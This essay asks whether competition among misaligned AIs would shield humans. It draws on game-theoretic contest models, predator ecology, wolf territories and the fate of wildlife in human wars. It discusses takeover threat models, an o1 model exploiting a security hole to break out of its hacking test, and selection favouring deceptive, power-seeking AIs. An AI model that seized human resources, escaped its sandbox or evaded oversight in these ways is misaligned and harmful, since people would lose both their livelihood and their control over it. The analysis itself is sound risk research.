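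Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether AIs would want so much. An AI that always did whatever best served a single goal might well want to control everything, but systems can be goal-directed to different degrees. A simple thermostat turns on the heat, a better one might also open and close the windows, and only a very extreme one would build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. Grace thinks many useful AIs could be what she calls weak pseudo-agents, which push toward a goal without searching for strange new ways to reach it. Such an AI could run Walmart profitably, with forecasts and long-term plans, and never consider taking over the world to benefit Walmart. Customers might even prefer this kind of AI, since employers often like people who predictably follow the rules.

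Yudkowsky thinks companies will want something more ambitious. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would consider it a failure and build another. Training AIs to solve hard problems also teaches them not to give up. In his example, OpenAI's o1 model was taking a hacking test, but the software it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a security hole in the computer running the test, used it to start a new copy of the software, and had that copy hand over the answer. This shows how persistent an AI can be at an assigned task, but not that it wants its own power plants, so Grace could still be right about most systems.

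But she would need to be right about nearly all of them. If each AI had an independent 20 percent chance of wanting to expand without limit, a group of ten would include at least one such AI 89 percent of the time. The others might be able to restrain it, but only if they cared enough to try.

Grace's argument also doesn't support the claim that AIs would be too busy fighting to harm humans. AIs that were satisfied with a modest supply of electricity would have little reason to take ours, but also little reason to fight each other. AIs that wanted electricity badly enough to go to war would probably want the human supply too.

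### What a rival changes

A simple model shows how a rival could make even small human holdings worth taking. Suppose that two AIs have 49 units of resources each and humans have 2. The AIs are going to fight, and if they enter the fight with *r*₁ and *r*₂ units, the first one's chance of winning is

*r*₁ᵐ / (*r*₁ᵐ + *r*₂ᵐ).

Economists use this formula for all kinds of contests, including lobbying and war. The exponent *m* measures how much an advantage in resources matters. If *m* is 0, both sides are equally likely to win. If *m* is very large, the side with slightly more resources almost always wins.

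With 49 units each, both AIs have a 50 percent chance. If one of them takes the humans' 2 units, it has 51 against 49:

| *m* | Chance of winning after taking the 2 units |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 50 | 88% |

An AI without a rival would have 98 units and could get 2 more by robbing humans. If an AI has a rival and the winner of their fight ends up with all 100 units, taking the same 2 units from humans gains it 1 unit on average when *m* is 1, 2 units when *m* is 2, and about 10 when *m* is 10. So a rival makes human resources less valuable to an AI if the fight is mostly luck (low *m*), but can make them several times more valuable if small advantages matter a lot (high *m*).

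Suppose that *m* is 10 and both AIs can grab the humans' 2 units. An AI that holds back while its rival takes both units wins only 40 percent of the time. If both grab and get 1 unit each, their chances return to 50 percent, so neither AI has gained anything even though humans have lost everything they had. Each AI would still choose to grab, because grabbing improves its chances whatever the other one does.

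This can be true even if grabbing is wasteful. If each AI uses up 1.5 units by taking part, both end up with 48.5 and would have been better off leaving humans alone. But if only one held back, it would face a rival with 49.5 units and win just 47 percent of the time.

The humans' 2 units matter most when the AIs are evenly matched. If one AI had 60 units and the other 38, the weaker one would raise its chance of winning only from 1 percent to 1.7 percent by robbing humans. But a fight would keep the AIs busy for long only if they were evenly matched, so the rivalries that would distract them most are also the ones in which they would gain most from taking human resources.

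The numbers also apply to a fairly late stage, when humans have already lost control of almost everything. At an early stage, each AI might have 1 unit and humans 98. An AI that took one unit from humans would double its strength and win against the other AI two-thirds of the time, even with *m* at 1. Humans would still be strong enough to make this very risky, but the temptation would be much greater.

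The formula leaves out how long it takes to turn a resource into an advantage. A short war would mainly endanger things that AIs could use immediately, but a long one would give them time to use almost anything. In a 30-day war, for example, an AI could use a captured data center, but a wheat field would be nearly worthless to it. If the war lasted for years, it could cover the field with solar panels.

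### Guarding human resources from a rival

Rival AIs might also protect what humans have. If neither AI wants the other to get the humans' 2 units, each could guard them. Wu has roughly this in mind when describing one AI stopping another from wiping out humanity.

But there are other ways to keep something from a rival. Suppose again that *m* is 10, and that an AI uses up 0.5 units to seize the human resources, 1 unit to guard them and 0.1 units to destroy them. If it does nothing, its rival will seize them, also using up 0.5 units.

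| What the AI does | Its units | Rival's units | Its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49 | 50.5 | 43% |
| Guards them | 48 | 49 | 45% |
| Destroys them | 48.9 | 49 | 49% |
| Seizes them | 50.5 | 49 | 57% |

For an AI, guarding the resources humans hold is better than letting a rival have them, but seizing or destroying them is better still. The values assigned to these options are invented, but it seems reasonable that guarding would take more effort than destroying, since the AI would have to protect a power plant for as long as it stands.

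Guarding human resources could be an AI's best option under different conditions. The AI might be able to protect them just by threatening to retaliate, which would use none of its own resources if the rival believed the threat. Its chance of winning would then be 50 percent, slightly better than if it destroyed them. Seizing them would also have to use up more than the 2 units they are worth in this example. That could happen if people fought back effectively, or if the resources stopped working without them. Guarding would therefore make more sense for a chip factory that only its engineers knew how to run than for a lithium deposit.

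Even then, humans would keep their property only until one AI had beaten the other.

### Harm without a war

AIs could also ruin what people need without fighting over it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes one way this could happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his scenario, competing companies buy software that can manage their staff, and any company that doesn't use it falls behind. Over time, software and robots replace nearly all the workers at companies that supply materials, buildings and power. These companies form what Critch calls a production web and trade mostly with each other, in digital currencies that regulators can't follow.

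People do well at first. The former workers get generous retirement packages and everyone can buy cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies are harming anyone. By the time people agree that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the factories are too well defended and too important to daily life to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need to survive but machines don't, gradually run out.

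Owning little that AIs want might not keep humans safe. If several AIs all needed clean water, each would have some reason to preserve it, but if they had no use for oxygen, they would lack that reason to preserve the oxygen people need.

Critch tells the story in several ways. In one, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate along with everyone else, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with looser ones. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, fixing the AI at one company would do little to change the direction of the whole economy.

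One objection is that a well-behaved company could automate just as thoroughly, trade just as quickly, and use its profits to benefit its shareholders. Because those shareholders need breathable air, competition alone wouldn't make the company poison them. Critch's scenario works only if many of the companies end up pursuing something their owners don't want, and Critch mostly assumes this by making the companies' true objectives large networks that nobody understands.

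Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection can act on anything that varies, gets copied and differs in success, and that AIs do all three. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI never to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will sometimes make more money, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks expects the most influential AIs to become deceptive, power-seeking and uninterested in cooperating with humans, even if no one designs them that way and some developers make theirs altruistic. Competition would also push people to supervise their AIs less and less, because checking everything is slow.

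A small advantage can be enough for the less scrupulous AIs to become the majority. If they start out as 1 percent of the population and multiply 1 percent faster in each generation, they make up half of it after about 460 generations and more than 99 percent after 1,000. That many generations would take thousands of years for animals, but Hendrycks thinks several generations of AIs could pass within minutes.

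The calculation assumes that breaking rules gives an AI an advantage. If courts and customers punish it heavily enough, the advantage goes to honest AIs, and Hendrycks himself recommends institutions that reward cooperation. Selection would also be very slow to remove kindness that used almost no resources. An AI that gave up 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy to leave Earth its sunlight would take a couple of billion generations to fall noticeably behind. It would fall behind much faster if it left humans a power grid that its rivals were willing to take.

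### Competition for electricity today

Data centers already compete with other users for electricity, although companies rather than AIs decide to build them. The International Energy Agency expects data centers to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by the end of the decade, twice as much as now, mainly because of AI (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). That is an average of about 114 gigawatts, or a seventh of the power all human bodies run on.

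Data centers still use a small share of the world's electricity. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA figures in Changemakr Asia's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027*, so data centers accounted for less than 2 percent. But their use rose by 17 percent that year, as Modern Power Systems reports, while total electricity use rose by 3 percent. If total demand keeps growing at the pace the IEA forecasts for 2026 and 2027, data centers will use around 3 percent of the world's electricity in 2030.

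Global averages don't show how scarce some resources have become. Orders for gas turbines to power data centers rose 70 percent in 2025, and transformers and grid connections are also in short supply, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. By 2027, one rack of servers in an advanced data center could need as much power at its peak as 65 households. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting for a grid connection, including wind and solar farms as well as data centers.

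Technology companies have kept seeking resources while competing with each other. The five largest spent heavily in 2025 and, according to Modern Power Systems, were expected to increase their investment by another 75 percent in 2026. A company that is afraid of falling behind wants electricity sooner, and it will compete for turbines and grid connections with people who have no part in the rivalry.

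But the supply of electricity can grow, unlike the 2 units in the model. The IEA thinks better use of existing grids and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of the waiting projects. Its director, Fatih Birol, says in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that AI is "still an energy taker" but is also starting to drive new reactors and long-lasting storage. The companies also need customers and planning permission, so the public has ways to make them pay for new power lines or build somewhere else. The public would find it much harder to bargain with AIs that needed neither.

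## What happens to prey when predators compete

Many predators attack their competitors, unlike technology companies, which compete hard for electricity but don't attack each other's power plants. Predators can't hunt while they are fighting or avoiding rivals. Ecologists call the resulting loss of hunting success *interference*, and have studied it in spiders, fish and wolves. If predators stand for AIs and prey for humans, interference is a natural version of diversion.

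### How much interference it takes

John Beddington and a group led by Donald DeAngelis separately published a formula for interference in 1975:

kills per predator = *aN* / (1 + *ahN* + *c*(*P* − 1)).

Here *N* is the number of prey and *P* is the number of predators. In a day of searching, a predator finds a share *a* of the prey. It needs *h* days to catch and eat each one, and for every day it searches, it loses *c* days to each rival.

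Suppose *a* is 0.1, *N* is 100 and *h* is 0.05. A predator finds 10 prey in a day of searching and needs another half day to eat them, so it makes 10 kills every 1.5 days, or 6.7 a day.

If there is a second predator and *c* is 2, each loses two days to the other for every day it searches, so 10 kills take 3.5 days. Each predator kills about 2.9 prey a day and the two together kill about 5.7, so the prey are better off with two predators than with one. But if *c* is 0.5, 10 kills take only two days, and the two predators together kill 10 prey a day.

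The second predator helps the prey only if *c* is above 1.5, the value at which each predator spends half its time on the other. With five predators, each would have to spend more than four-fifths of its time on its rivals before the prey benefited. The idea that fighting would keep AIs from harming humans therefore depends on a demanding condition. Two AIs that each spent a third of their effort on the other could still do more damage in total than one AI without a rival.

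The condition is much easier to meet if the two predators share the strength that one would otherwise have had. Suppose that each is half the size of the original, finds half as many prey and takes twice as long to eat each one. Any interference at all then helps the prey:

| | Kills per predator per day | Total kills per day |
|---|---|---|
| One predator | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Two full-size predators, *c* = 0.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
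| Two full-size predators, *c* = 2 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| Two half-size predators, *c* = 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Two half-size predators, *c* = 2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

Two AIs that divide a fixed supply of chips are like the half-size predators. If the race between them leads people to build many more chips, the AIs are more like two full-size predators.

Interference also matters less when prey are plentiful. With 1,000 prey instead of 100, one full-size predator kills 16.7 a day. Two together kill 25, even with *c* still at 2, because eating takes up most of their time.

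Slower killing saves a prey population only if births replace the losses. If six prey are born every day, a herd of 100 shrinks when one predator kills 6.7 a day and grows when two rivals kill 5.7 between them. If none are born, the rivals still kill off the herd but take longer, halving it in 11.6 days compared with 9.4 for a single predator. Farmland and power plants don't reproduce, so if rivalry made AIs seize them more slowly, people would have more time but no lasting safety.

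### Experiments with several predators

Experiments usually compare the number of prey that two predators kill together with the number expected from their separate effects. *Emergent effects of multiple predators on prey survival* (McCoy, Stier and Osenberg, 2012) calls the result *risk reduction* if the predators kill fewer than expected and *risk enhancement* if they kill more.

Suppose a spider kills 40 percent of the insects in a cage and a beetle kills 30 percent. If they hunt independently, 60 percent of the insects survive the spider and 70 percent of those survive the beetle. That leaves 42 percent alive, so 58 percent die. This is the most common way ecologists predict the combined effect of predators, according to *Incorporating nonlinearity with generalized functional responses to simulate multiple predator effects*.

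Andrew Sih and colleagues reviewed such experiments in 1998 and found that predators killed fewer prey than predicted in 20 of 27 comparisons. This risk reduction doesn't mean that prey are safer with two predators than with one, so the finding supports the idea that rivalry protects the weak less than it seems to. If half the insects in the cage die, that counts as risk reduction because 50 percent is less than the predicted 58 percent, but the spider alone would have killed only 40 percent.

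The count of 20 out of 27 is also rough. McCoy and colleagues point out that the usual methods ignore that kill rates level off when prey are abundant, or that prey run out during the experiment. Experiments that add a second predator to the first have therefore overstated risk enhancement, while those that keep the total number of predators constant have tended to overstate risk reduction.

Even the same two predators can have opposite effects in different conditions. In *Turbidity-induced changes in emergent effects of multiple predators with different foraging strategies*, two predators hunted small fish called bluegill. Largemouth bass cruise in search of food, while muskellunge lie in wait. Together, they ate more bluegill than expected in clear water, fewer than expected in moderately cloudy water, and about the expected number in very cloudy water.

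Prey are most likely to benefit when predators also eat each other, which ecologists call *intraguild predation*. Deborah Finke, working with Robert Denno, tested this in a salt marsh where spiders and predatory bugs eat planthoppers, insects that feed on cordgrass. For her dissertation, *Predator diversity, habitat complexity and the strength of terrestrial trophic cascades*, she compared a food web with one predator species to a food web with several. The more diverse predators controlled the planthoppers less well, so the grass benefited less from them. *Predator diversity and the functioning of ecosystems* describes a follow-up that varied the share of predator species that eat other predators. As that share rose, the predators controlled the planthoppers less well and the plants grew less.

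Finke also found that a layer of dead grass weakened this effect. The grass gave the predators places to hide from each other, so they controlled the planthoppers better. AIs with good defenses against one another might likewise have more effort to spare for other things.

*The influence of intraguild predation on prey suppression and prey release* (Vance-Chalcraft, Rosenheim and colleagues, 2007) combined the results of many experiments. When each predator could eat the other, a single predator species reduced prey more than several did together. This is probably the best evidence from ecology that fighting among the strong can protect the weak, and AIs at war would also be able to destroy one another. But the effect didn't appear when only one of the predators could eat the other, or when neither could.

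Evidence on predators in general suggests that prey are not safer when several species hunt them. Griffin, Byrnes and Cardinale (2013), in *Effects of predator richness on prey suppression*, drew on 46 experiments published since 2005. Several predator species together reduced prey more than the average single species did, but not more than the most effective one. If AIs followed this pattern, people would be about as badly off with several AIs as with the most dangerous one alone.

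Predators that hunt in different ways can be worse for prey than the most effective single species. Greenop, Woodcock and colleagues (2018), in *Functional diversity positively affects prey suppression by invertebrate predators*, analyzed 51 studies of 73 predator species and 35 prey species. They scored how much the predators differed in where they hunted, how they caught prey and how varied their diets were. The more the predators differed, the more they reduced prey compared with the best single predator. Two AIs with similar abilities might get in each other's way, but if one specialized in hacking and the other in robots, people would find it harder to protect themselves from both.

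All the studies that Greenop and colleagues used took place in enclosures, and about 70 percent of the comparisons involved just two predator species. A spider in a cage can't move away to avoid a rival, so these experiments may not show how strongly larger animals interfere with each other in the wild.

### Deer between wolf packs

Wolves are the best-known example from the wild. L. David Mech began radio-tracking them in Minnesota's Superior National Forest in 1968. Mech (2009) reports in *Long-Term Research on Wolves in the Superior National Forest* that his team trapped 712 wolves from at least 15 packs over the next 38 years, in an area of about 2,060 square kilometers. Every pack they tracked had its own territory, with a strip one to two kilometers wide around the edge where neighboring packs traveled but spent less time. Packs that met there fought, often to the death.

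When deer became scarce early in the study, most of the remaining deer lived in these strips. Mech proposed in 1977 that wolves avoided hunting there until they were desperate, because they might run into neighboring packs. The survivors' offspring could then repopulate the rest of the forest.

Other evidence fits this explanation. Hoskinson and Mech (1976), in *White-tailed deer migration and its role in wolf predation*, tracked deer that lived along the edges of wolf territories in both summer and winter. The deer were 5.4 years old on average when caught and lived at least another 2.6 years, which was unusually long. Mech and Harper (2002), in *Differential use of a Wolf, Canis lupus, pack territory edge and core*, located one pack 418 times and found it less often per unit of area in the outer two kilometers of its territory than in the core.

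Other wolves caused two-thirds of the known natural deaths among collared wolves in Yellowstone between 1995 and 2015, according to *Territoriality and inter pack aggression in gray wolves* (2016). In Mech's *Buffer zones of territories of gray wolves as regions of intraspecific strife* (1994), 41 percent of 22 wolves killed by other wolves died within a kilometer of the edge of their territory. If a territory of average size were a circle, the outer kilometer would make up about 29 percent of its area, so the deaths were only moderately concentrated there. But if wolves spend less time near the edge, it is more dangerous per hour than it appears from these percentages.

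Wolves might hunt less at the edge of their territory even if they weren't afraid of their neighbors. *Wolf-deer interactions*, by White, Lewis and Murray, presents a mathematical model in which deer and wolves could end up in separate areas because packs have to care for their pups. A wolf that keeps returning to the den will hunt less at the far end of its territory.

Evidence from another Minnesota forest suggests that the number of deer killed near a territory's edge also depends on whether another pack lives across it. Fritts and Mech, in *Ecology of a Wolf Population in Minnesota*, mapped 78 deer kills. Only 8 were within a kilometer of a territory's edge, compared with about 16 if the kills had been spread evenly. Of the 21 kills or suspected kills within two kilometers of the edge, just 5 were across from another pack's territory. The other 16 were next to farmland, wide marshes or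 forest without a pack. Newly formed packs didn't seem to avoid the edges, perhaps because they hadn't learned where the boundaries were. New AIs might similarly disrupt a standoff that older ones had learned to maintain.

Rivalry between packs didn't save the deer in the northeastern half of Mech's study area, though. Mech and Karns (1977), in *Role of the wolf in a deer decline in the Superior National Forest*, blamed severe winters, deteriorating habitat and wolves for the collapse of the deer population across 3,000 square kilometers. Nelson and Mech (2006), in *A 3-decade Dearth of Deer in a Wolf-dominated Ecosystem*, spent 250 hours flying over part of this region in late winter between 1976 and 2004. They found 65 moose that wolves had killed or eaten, but only two deer.

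By the end of that time, deer had increased nearby and some of the forest had food for them again. Some deer came back each summer but left before winter. Nelson and Mech could find no reason for this except wolves and the migration routes that deer learn from their mothers. Several packs still divided the area, and they had enough moose to eat without any deer.

It is also unclear where a buffer zone between AIs would be. The zones between warring human groups and between wolf packs have protected game because a hunter has to enter them in person. AIs that compete over computer networks may not have such borders. Even if they did, most people would have to move to live in a buffer zone.

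### When the stronger species wants the land

Wolves eat deer, but AIs would be more likely to compete for people's land and electricity than for their bodies. A better comparison might be a stronger species competing with a weaker one for habitat.

In the 1930s, the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, on a limited food supply. Each species thrived on its own. When he put them together, one kept growing and the other died out, although neither attacked the other. Ecologists call this *competitive exclusion*. Two species that rely on the same limited resource in the same way can't coexist forever if one is better at using it.

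A standard model of competition shows what would change if there were two strong species instead of one. Suppose that a weak species can reach a population of 100 on its own, that each member of a strong species uses enough habitat to support 0.8 members of the weak one, and that the weak species has no effect on the strong one. If there is one strong species and it also reaches 100, it leaves room for 100 − 0.8 × 100 = 20 of the weak species.

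If another strong species with the same abilities is added, each strong species grows until its own population plus *b* times its rival's equals 100, where *b* measures how much the two crowd each other. Each therefore levels off at 100/(1 + *b*).

| | Strong species' total population | Room for the weak species |
|---|---|---|
| One strong species | 100 | 20 |
| Two, *b* = 0.5 | 133 | 0 |
| Two, *b* = 1 | 100 | 20 |
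| Two, *b* = 1.5 | 80 | 36 |

The weak species does better only when *b* is above 1, meaning that each strong species harms the other more than it harms itself by crowding. But the balance between them doesn't last, because once one gets slightly ahead, it drives out the other and grows back to 100, again leaving room for only 20 of the weak species. The strong species can coexist permanently if *b* is below 1, usually because they use somewhat different resources, but then they take up more habitat together than either would alone.

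In this model, rivalry protects the weak species only until one rival wins, and a stable rivalry leaves it worse off. If one AI ran on solar power and another on nuclear power, they might coexist for a long time but would probably leave less for humans than either would alone.

Farming shows how competition for land can remove a species that survives its predators. By 1920, deer had become fairly common in northern Minnesota, where wolves lived. But farming and subsistence hunting had nearly eliminated them from the state's prairies, according to *The Ecological Relationship of Gray Wolves and White-tailed Deer in Minnesota*. Worldwide, clearing land for farms and other uses puts more pressure on land species than hunting does. Farmers compete with each other for land and customers, and if anything this gives them more reason to plow.

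### Species that leave each other alone

A more hopeful argument from ecology is that powerful species rarely wipe out the others around them. Sometimes both sides benefit, as when people keep bees to pollinate crops, and sometimes they avoid each other, as divers and jellyfish do. Usually the stronger side ignores the weaker one, as humans ignore most plankton. If this is how nature normally works, we might expect even misaligned AIs to cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them.

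In Ethiopia, wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young. The leading explanation is that the monkeys help the wolves find rodents and the wolves keep other predators away. The arrangement works because a wolf gains more from a calm group of geladas than from eating one of them. To be spared by AIs in the same way, people would have to offer them something similarly hard to get elsewhere.

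People have one advantage over most animals: they can negotiate. Katja Grace has pointed out that people might well hire ants to clean narrow pipes or carry out surveillance if they could talk to them. AIs and people can already talk to each other, so they could find trades that people and animals miss. But people would have no reason to hire ants for work that tiny robots could do for less.

The bigger problem is the argument's choice of cases. Suppose humans have encountered 1,000 species. Of these, 950 live in places people don't want, and all survive. The other 50 live on good farmland, and people wipe out 30. Only 3 percent of all the species have died out, but 60 percent of those on good farmland have. If we counted only species that are still alive, we would find no extinctions.

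These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters which species we compare humans to. Most of the ocean's plankton have nothing that people want. Humans are more like the species on farmland, because they live on the same planet as the power plants and chip factories that AIs would need, at least at first. Human indifference has been disastrous for many rainforest species because people wanted the land where those species lived.

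The argument's standard for success is also low. People kill huge numbers of mosquitoes, but mosquitoes as a group are in no danger of extinction, so their relationship with humans counts as tolerable. Domestic cats also meet the standard, since they get regular meals. People who lived like cats would survive, and some might be very comfortable, but they would no longer control their future.

Defenders of the hopeful view can reply that greater ability also makes peaceful options easier. A diver with better equipment can avoid jellyfish more easily, so he has less reason to kill them. That seems right for AIs that want to avoid trouble, but not for AIs that want land. An AI that leaves a field to humans gives up whatever it could have made there, and a more capable AI gives up more.

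None of these peaceful relationships depends on the stronger species fighting each other. The geladas are the closest to an exception, since the wolves may protect them from other predators. But the wolves would do this because the monkeys are useful to them, not because other predators keep the wolves busy. An AI might similarly guard a chip factory that only its human engineers could run.

### How AIs differ from wolves

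Bill Route writes on the International Wolf Center's website that wolf populations usually fall two to five years after their main prey declines. This gives the prey a chance to recover. AIs that could run their own power plants and factories wouldn't decline when humans did. They would be more like the Minnesota wolves that lived on moose for decades after the deer had gone.

Appetite also limits how much harm a predator does. In the interference formula, a predator can't kill more than 1/*h* prey per day, or 20 when *h* is 0.05, however many prey there are. Wolves sometimes kill more deer than they need, as Route reports they did during the decline in the Superior National Forest, but they have little use for a large surplus. An AI preparing for war could probably use a thousand extra power plants, and it could also build more machines to seize them.

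A wolf can die in a fight with another pack, so it has a strong reason to stay out of contested areas. An AI with backup copies might lose only some equipment, so it could take risks at the edge of a rival's territory that a wolf wouldn't. People living there would then have less protection than deer do in the areas wolves avoid.

Finally, wolf packs mark their territories with scent, which roughly divides the forest and makes fights less likely. But two packs can't agree to share the deer in the strip between them and then check that neither takes too many. AIs might be able to do both, and if they did, neither side would have to stay out of the area between them.

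## What happens to bystanders in human wars

When humans fight each other, wild animals are in roughly the position humans would be in during a war among AIs. They are much weaker than either side, and they have things the fighters want, such as meat, ivory and land. Wars have helped some wild animals and nearly wiped out others.

### Fish in the world wars

The Second World War almost stopped fishing in the North Sea. Navies laid mines there, turned trawlers into minesweepers and drafted their crews. British steam trawlers, the largest fleet, spent 97 percent less time fishing in 1941 than in 1938. In *An unintended experiment in fisheries science*, Beare, Hölker and colleagues used catches that research ships made off northeast Scotland between 1928 and 1958 to work out how this affected the fish.

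| | Catch per hour, 1939 | Catch per hour, 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Cod | 4 kg | 36 kg |
| Haddock | 11 kg | 59 kg |
| Whiting | 5 kg | 16 kg |

Older fish benefited most. Ten-year-old haddock became almost 12 times as common, and two-year-olds nearly three times as common. Changes in temperature, salinity and weather patterns didn't explain the increase in adult fish, so the lack of fishing probably did.

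The benefit didn't last. Rijnsdorp and Millner (1996), in *Trends in population dynamics and exploitation of North Sea plaice*, compiled an index of how many plaice boats caught for a given amount of fishing:

| | Before the war | Just after | A few years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 0.37 (1913) | 0.72 (1919) | 0.40 (1922) |
| Second World War | 0.39 (1938) | 1.32 (1946) | 0.47 (1950) |

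After both wars, the index lost about nine-tenths of its gain within three or four years.

Many fish populations got no relief from fishing, even during World War II. Holm (2012), in *World War II and the “Great Acceleration” of North Atlantic Fisheries*, found that European catches in the northeast Atlantic were still 2.5 million tonnes in 1941, down from 4.3 million in 1938. Denmark's catch tripled because there were few minefields off its coast and strong demand from Germany. German trawlers that could no longer work in the North Sea moved to the Baltic, as *German fishery’s adaptation to historic events, Western Baltic Sea, 1890–1950* also describes, and some trawled grounds where no commercial trawler had been before. According to *Flooded by herring*, Belgian catches of autumn herring rose tenfold, partly because the fish had become more common and partly because the boats were more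 powerful.

An AI that lost access to contested power plants might similarly look for electricity away from the fighting. People there could then be worse off than before the conflict started.

The war also made people better at fishing. Trawlers later used a radio navigation system developed by the British navy to return precisely to good fishing grounds, and they found shoals with the sonar that had detected submarines. Holm thinks the North Sea had lost most of its wartime gains by the mid-1950s. An AI that had won a long war would probably also be better at taking resources than when the war began.

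### Game between warring peoples

In August 1806, on the way back from the Pacific, the explorer William Clark wrote that he had seen the largest numbers of wild animals in the country between nations at war. Oregon State University quotes the remark in a summary of research on the expedition's journals. Hunters avoided these areas because they might meet enemies there, much as wolves avoid the edges of their territories.

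In 1999, the paleoecologists Paul Martin and Christine Szuter used the expedition's hunting records to test Clark's impression. They compared a "war zone" in what is now Montana with a "game sink" farther west, where people hunted all year:

| | Days | Large animals killed per day |
|---|---|---|
| War zone, spring and summer 1805 | 80 | 2.4 |
| War zone, summer 1806 | 50 | 6.4 |
| Game sink, fall 1805 | 50 | 0.56 |
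| Game sink, spring 1806 | 50 | 1.2 |

In the Columbia Basin, part of the game sink, the explorers found so little game that they ate 195 dogs and some of their horses.

Lyman and Wolverton (2002), in *The Late Prehistoric–Early Historic Game Sink in the Northwestern United States*, doubted that hunting explained the whole difference. Some of the days in the comparison fell outside the two areas, and their own count varied a lot within each. The party killed only 1.4 animals a day along one river in the war zone and 4.3 a day on one stretch of the game sink. The western land also produced about half as much grass, and its winters could be harsh. In the winter of 1880–81, one valley there lost 83 percent of its cattle. Bones from archaeological sites suggest that elk and bison had not been abundant in southeastern Washington even thousands of years earlier. Lyman and Wolverton still accept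 that hunting reduced the number of animals.

*Were Native People Keystone Predators?* reanalyzes the journals and agrees more with Martin and Szuter. It finds that the expedition reported abundant game only in the zones between warring tribes. Even there, predators rather than a shortage of food kept the herds from growing, so the animals were far from safe.

The historian Harold Hickerson found that deer in the upper Midwest were plentiful between the lands of the Sioux and the Chippewa while the two were at war. When they made peace, hunters returned and the deer declined, as Lamoka Ledger's *Buffer Zones and Prey Populations* recounts. This compares the same land in war and peace rather than different landscapes, which makes it more likely that the war had protected the deer.

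The most famous modern example is the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea, which is home to white-naped cranes, Asiatic black bears and the rare, goat-like Amur goral. The zone has protected them for over 70 years, much longer than either world war protected the plaice. But it was created by the armistice of 1953, when both armies agreed to pull back from the front line, and the three years of fighting before that killed a huge number of civilians. The zone is also only about 4 kilometers wide and 250 long, less than half a percent of the peninsula, and nearly everyone who lived there had to leave.

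### Wars that live off wildlife

Much more evidence points the other way. In *Warfare and wildlife declines in Africa's protected areas*, Daskin and Pringle (2018) studied 36 species of large plant-eating mammals in 126 protected areas across 19 countries between 1946 and 2010. They had data on 253 populations, according to Nature Asia, and 71 percent of the protected areas experienced conflict.

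Wildlife populations were stable in peacetime. They tended to shrink if there was even one year of conflict every two to five decades, and almost always shrank where conflict was common. The frequency of conflict predicted changes in their size better than any other factor in the analysis, including drought and the size of the protected area. Few populations disappeared entirely, though.

The number of people who died in a conflict made no significant difference to the animals, which suggests that bullets and bombs weren't the main problem. A later review, *Ecological Effects of Warfare on Wildlife* (Daskin and Pringle, 2022), attributes the harm mostly to hungry people hunting for meat, traffickers selling ivory and horn, and the collapse of law enforcement. Soldiers and officials often took part. During Mozambique's civil war, Gorongosa National Park lost more than 90 percent of its large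 herbivores, and several of its top predators disappeared.

Fighters have also killed animals to hurt someone else. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, charcoal producers controlled by local militias killed mountain gorillas to undermine the national park that protected them. An AI might likewise harm people because a rival was using or protecting them.

Africa has exceptions too. Zimbabwe's elephants multiplied during the war of the 1970s, reportedly because the bush was too dangerous even for poachers. In Colombia, war both protected and destroyed forest. Armed groups made people leave up to 30 percent of the forest standing because it hid fighters and coca fields, but people cleared other forests for cattle, coca and mining. Daskin and Pringle judge that the overall effect on forests was negative. After the peace agreement, fires in protected areas that rebels had controlled rose by 600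 percent in a year.

A simple formula shows why the same kind of war can help one population and ruin another. Suppose that people take *c* animals a year in peacetime, that war stops a share *d* of this, and that they take *w* more because of the war, to feed soldiers or buy weapons. The number they take in wartime is

*c*(1 − *d*) + *w*.

The animals are better off only if *w* is smaller than *cd*. Suppose that *d* is 97 percent, as it was for British trawlers, and *w* is 10:

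| | Taken in peacetime | Taken in wartime |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily fished sea | 100 | 13 |
| Well-guarded park | 5 | 10 |

War has the same effects in both places, but it saves most of the fish and doubles the losses in the park. The fish benefit so much because their losses in peacetime were very high.

An AI war would therefore help people most if the AIs were already taking nearly everything. If AIs at peace would have traded with people or obeyed laws that protected them, a war would prevent little harm and could do a lot of damage. The value of *w* would also be high if the AIs could use human power plants and factories against one another.

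### Caught in the crossfire

When navies requisitioned fishing boats during the Second World War, fewer fish were caught, but people who relied on the boats for food had less to eat. Holm estimates that fish landings in Europe fell from 18.7 kilograms per person in 1938 to 10.9 in 1941. Humans would rely on many of the things that AIs fought over, so civilians in human wars are probably a better guide than fish to how humans would fare.

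Some civilians die simply because they are near the fighting. Sweden was neutral in the Second World War, but at least 31 of its fishing boats sank in the North Sea, killing 91 fishermen. Mines sank 24 of the boats. Mines can sink neutral boats even when no battle is nearby, and some of those in the German Bight are still dangerous today.

Poor aim spreads the damage further. In 1941, a British study of aerial photographs found that only a third of the crews who thought they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. The air force soon began bombing whole cities, partly because it could rarely hit anything smaller at night.

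AIs would probably aim much better than humans. A drone that could recognize one server building might spare the apartment block next door. But accuracy doesn't protect bystanders if the damage spreads after the weapon hits. When Iraq destroyed oil facilities during the 1991 Gulf War, the pollution killed fish and seabirds hundreds of kilometers away.

### Armies that live off the land

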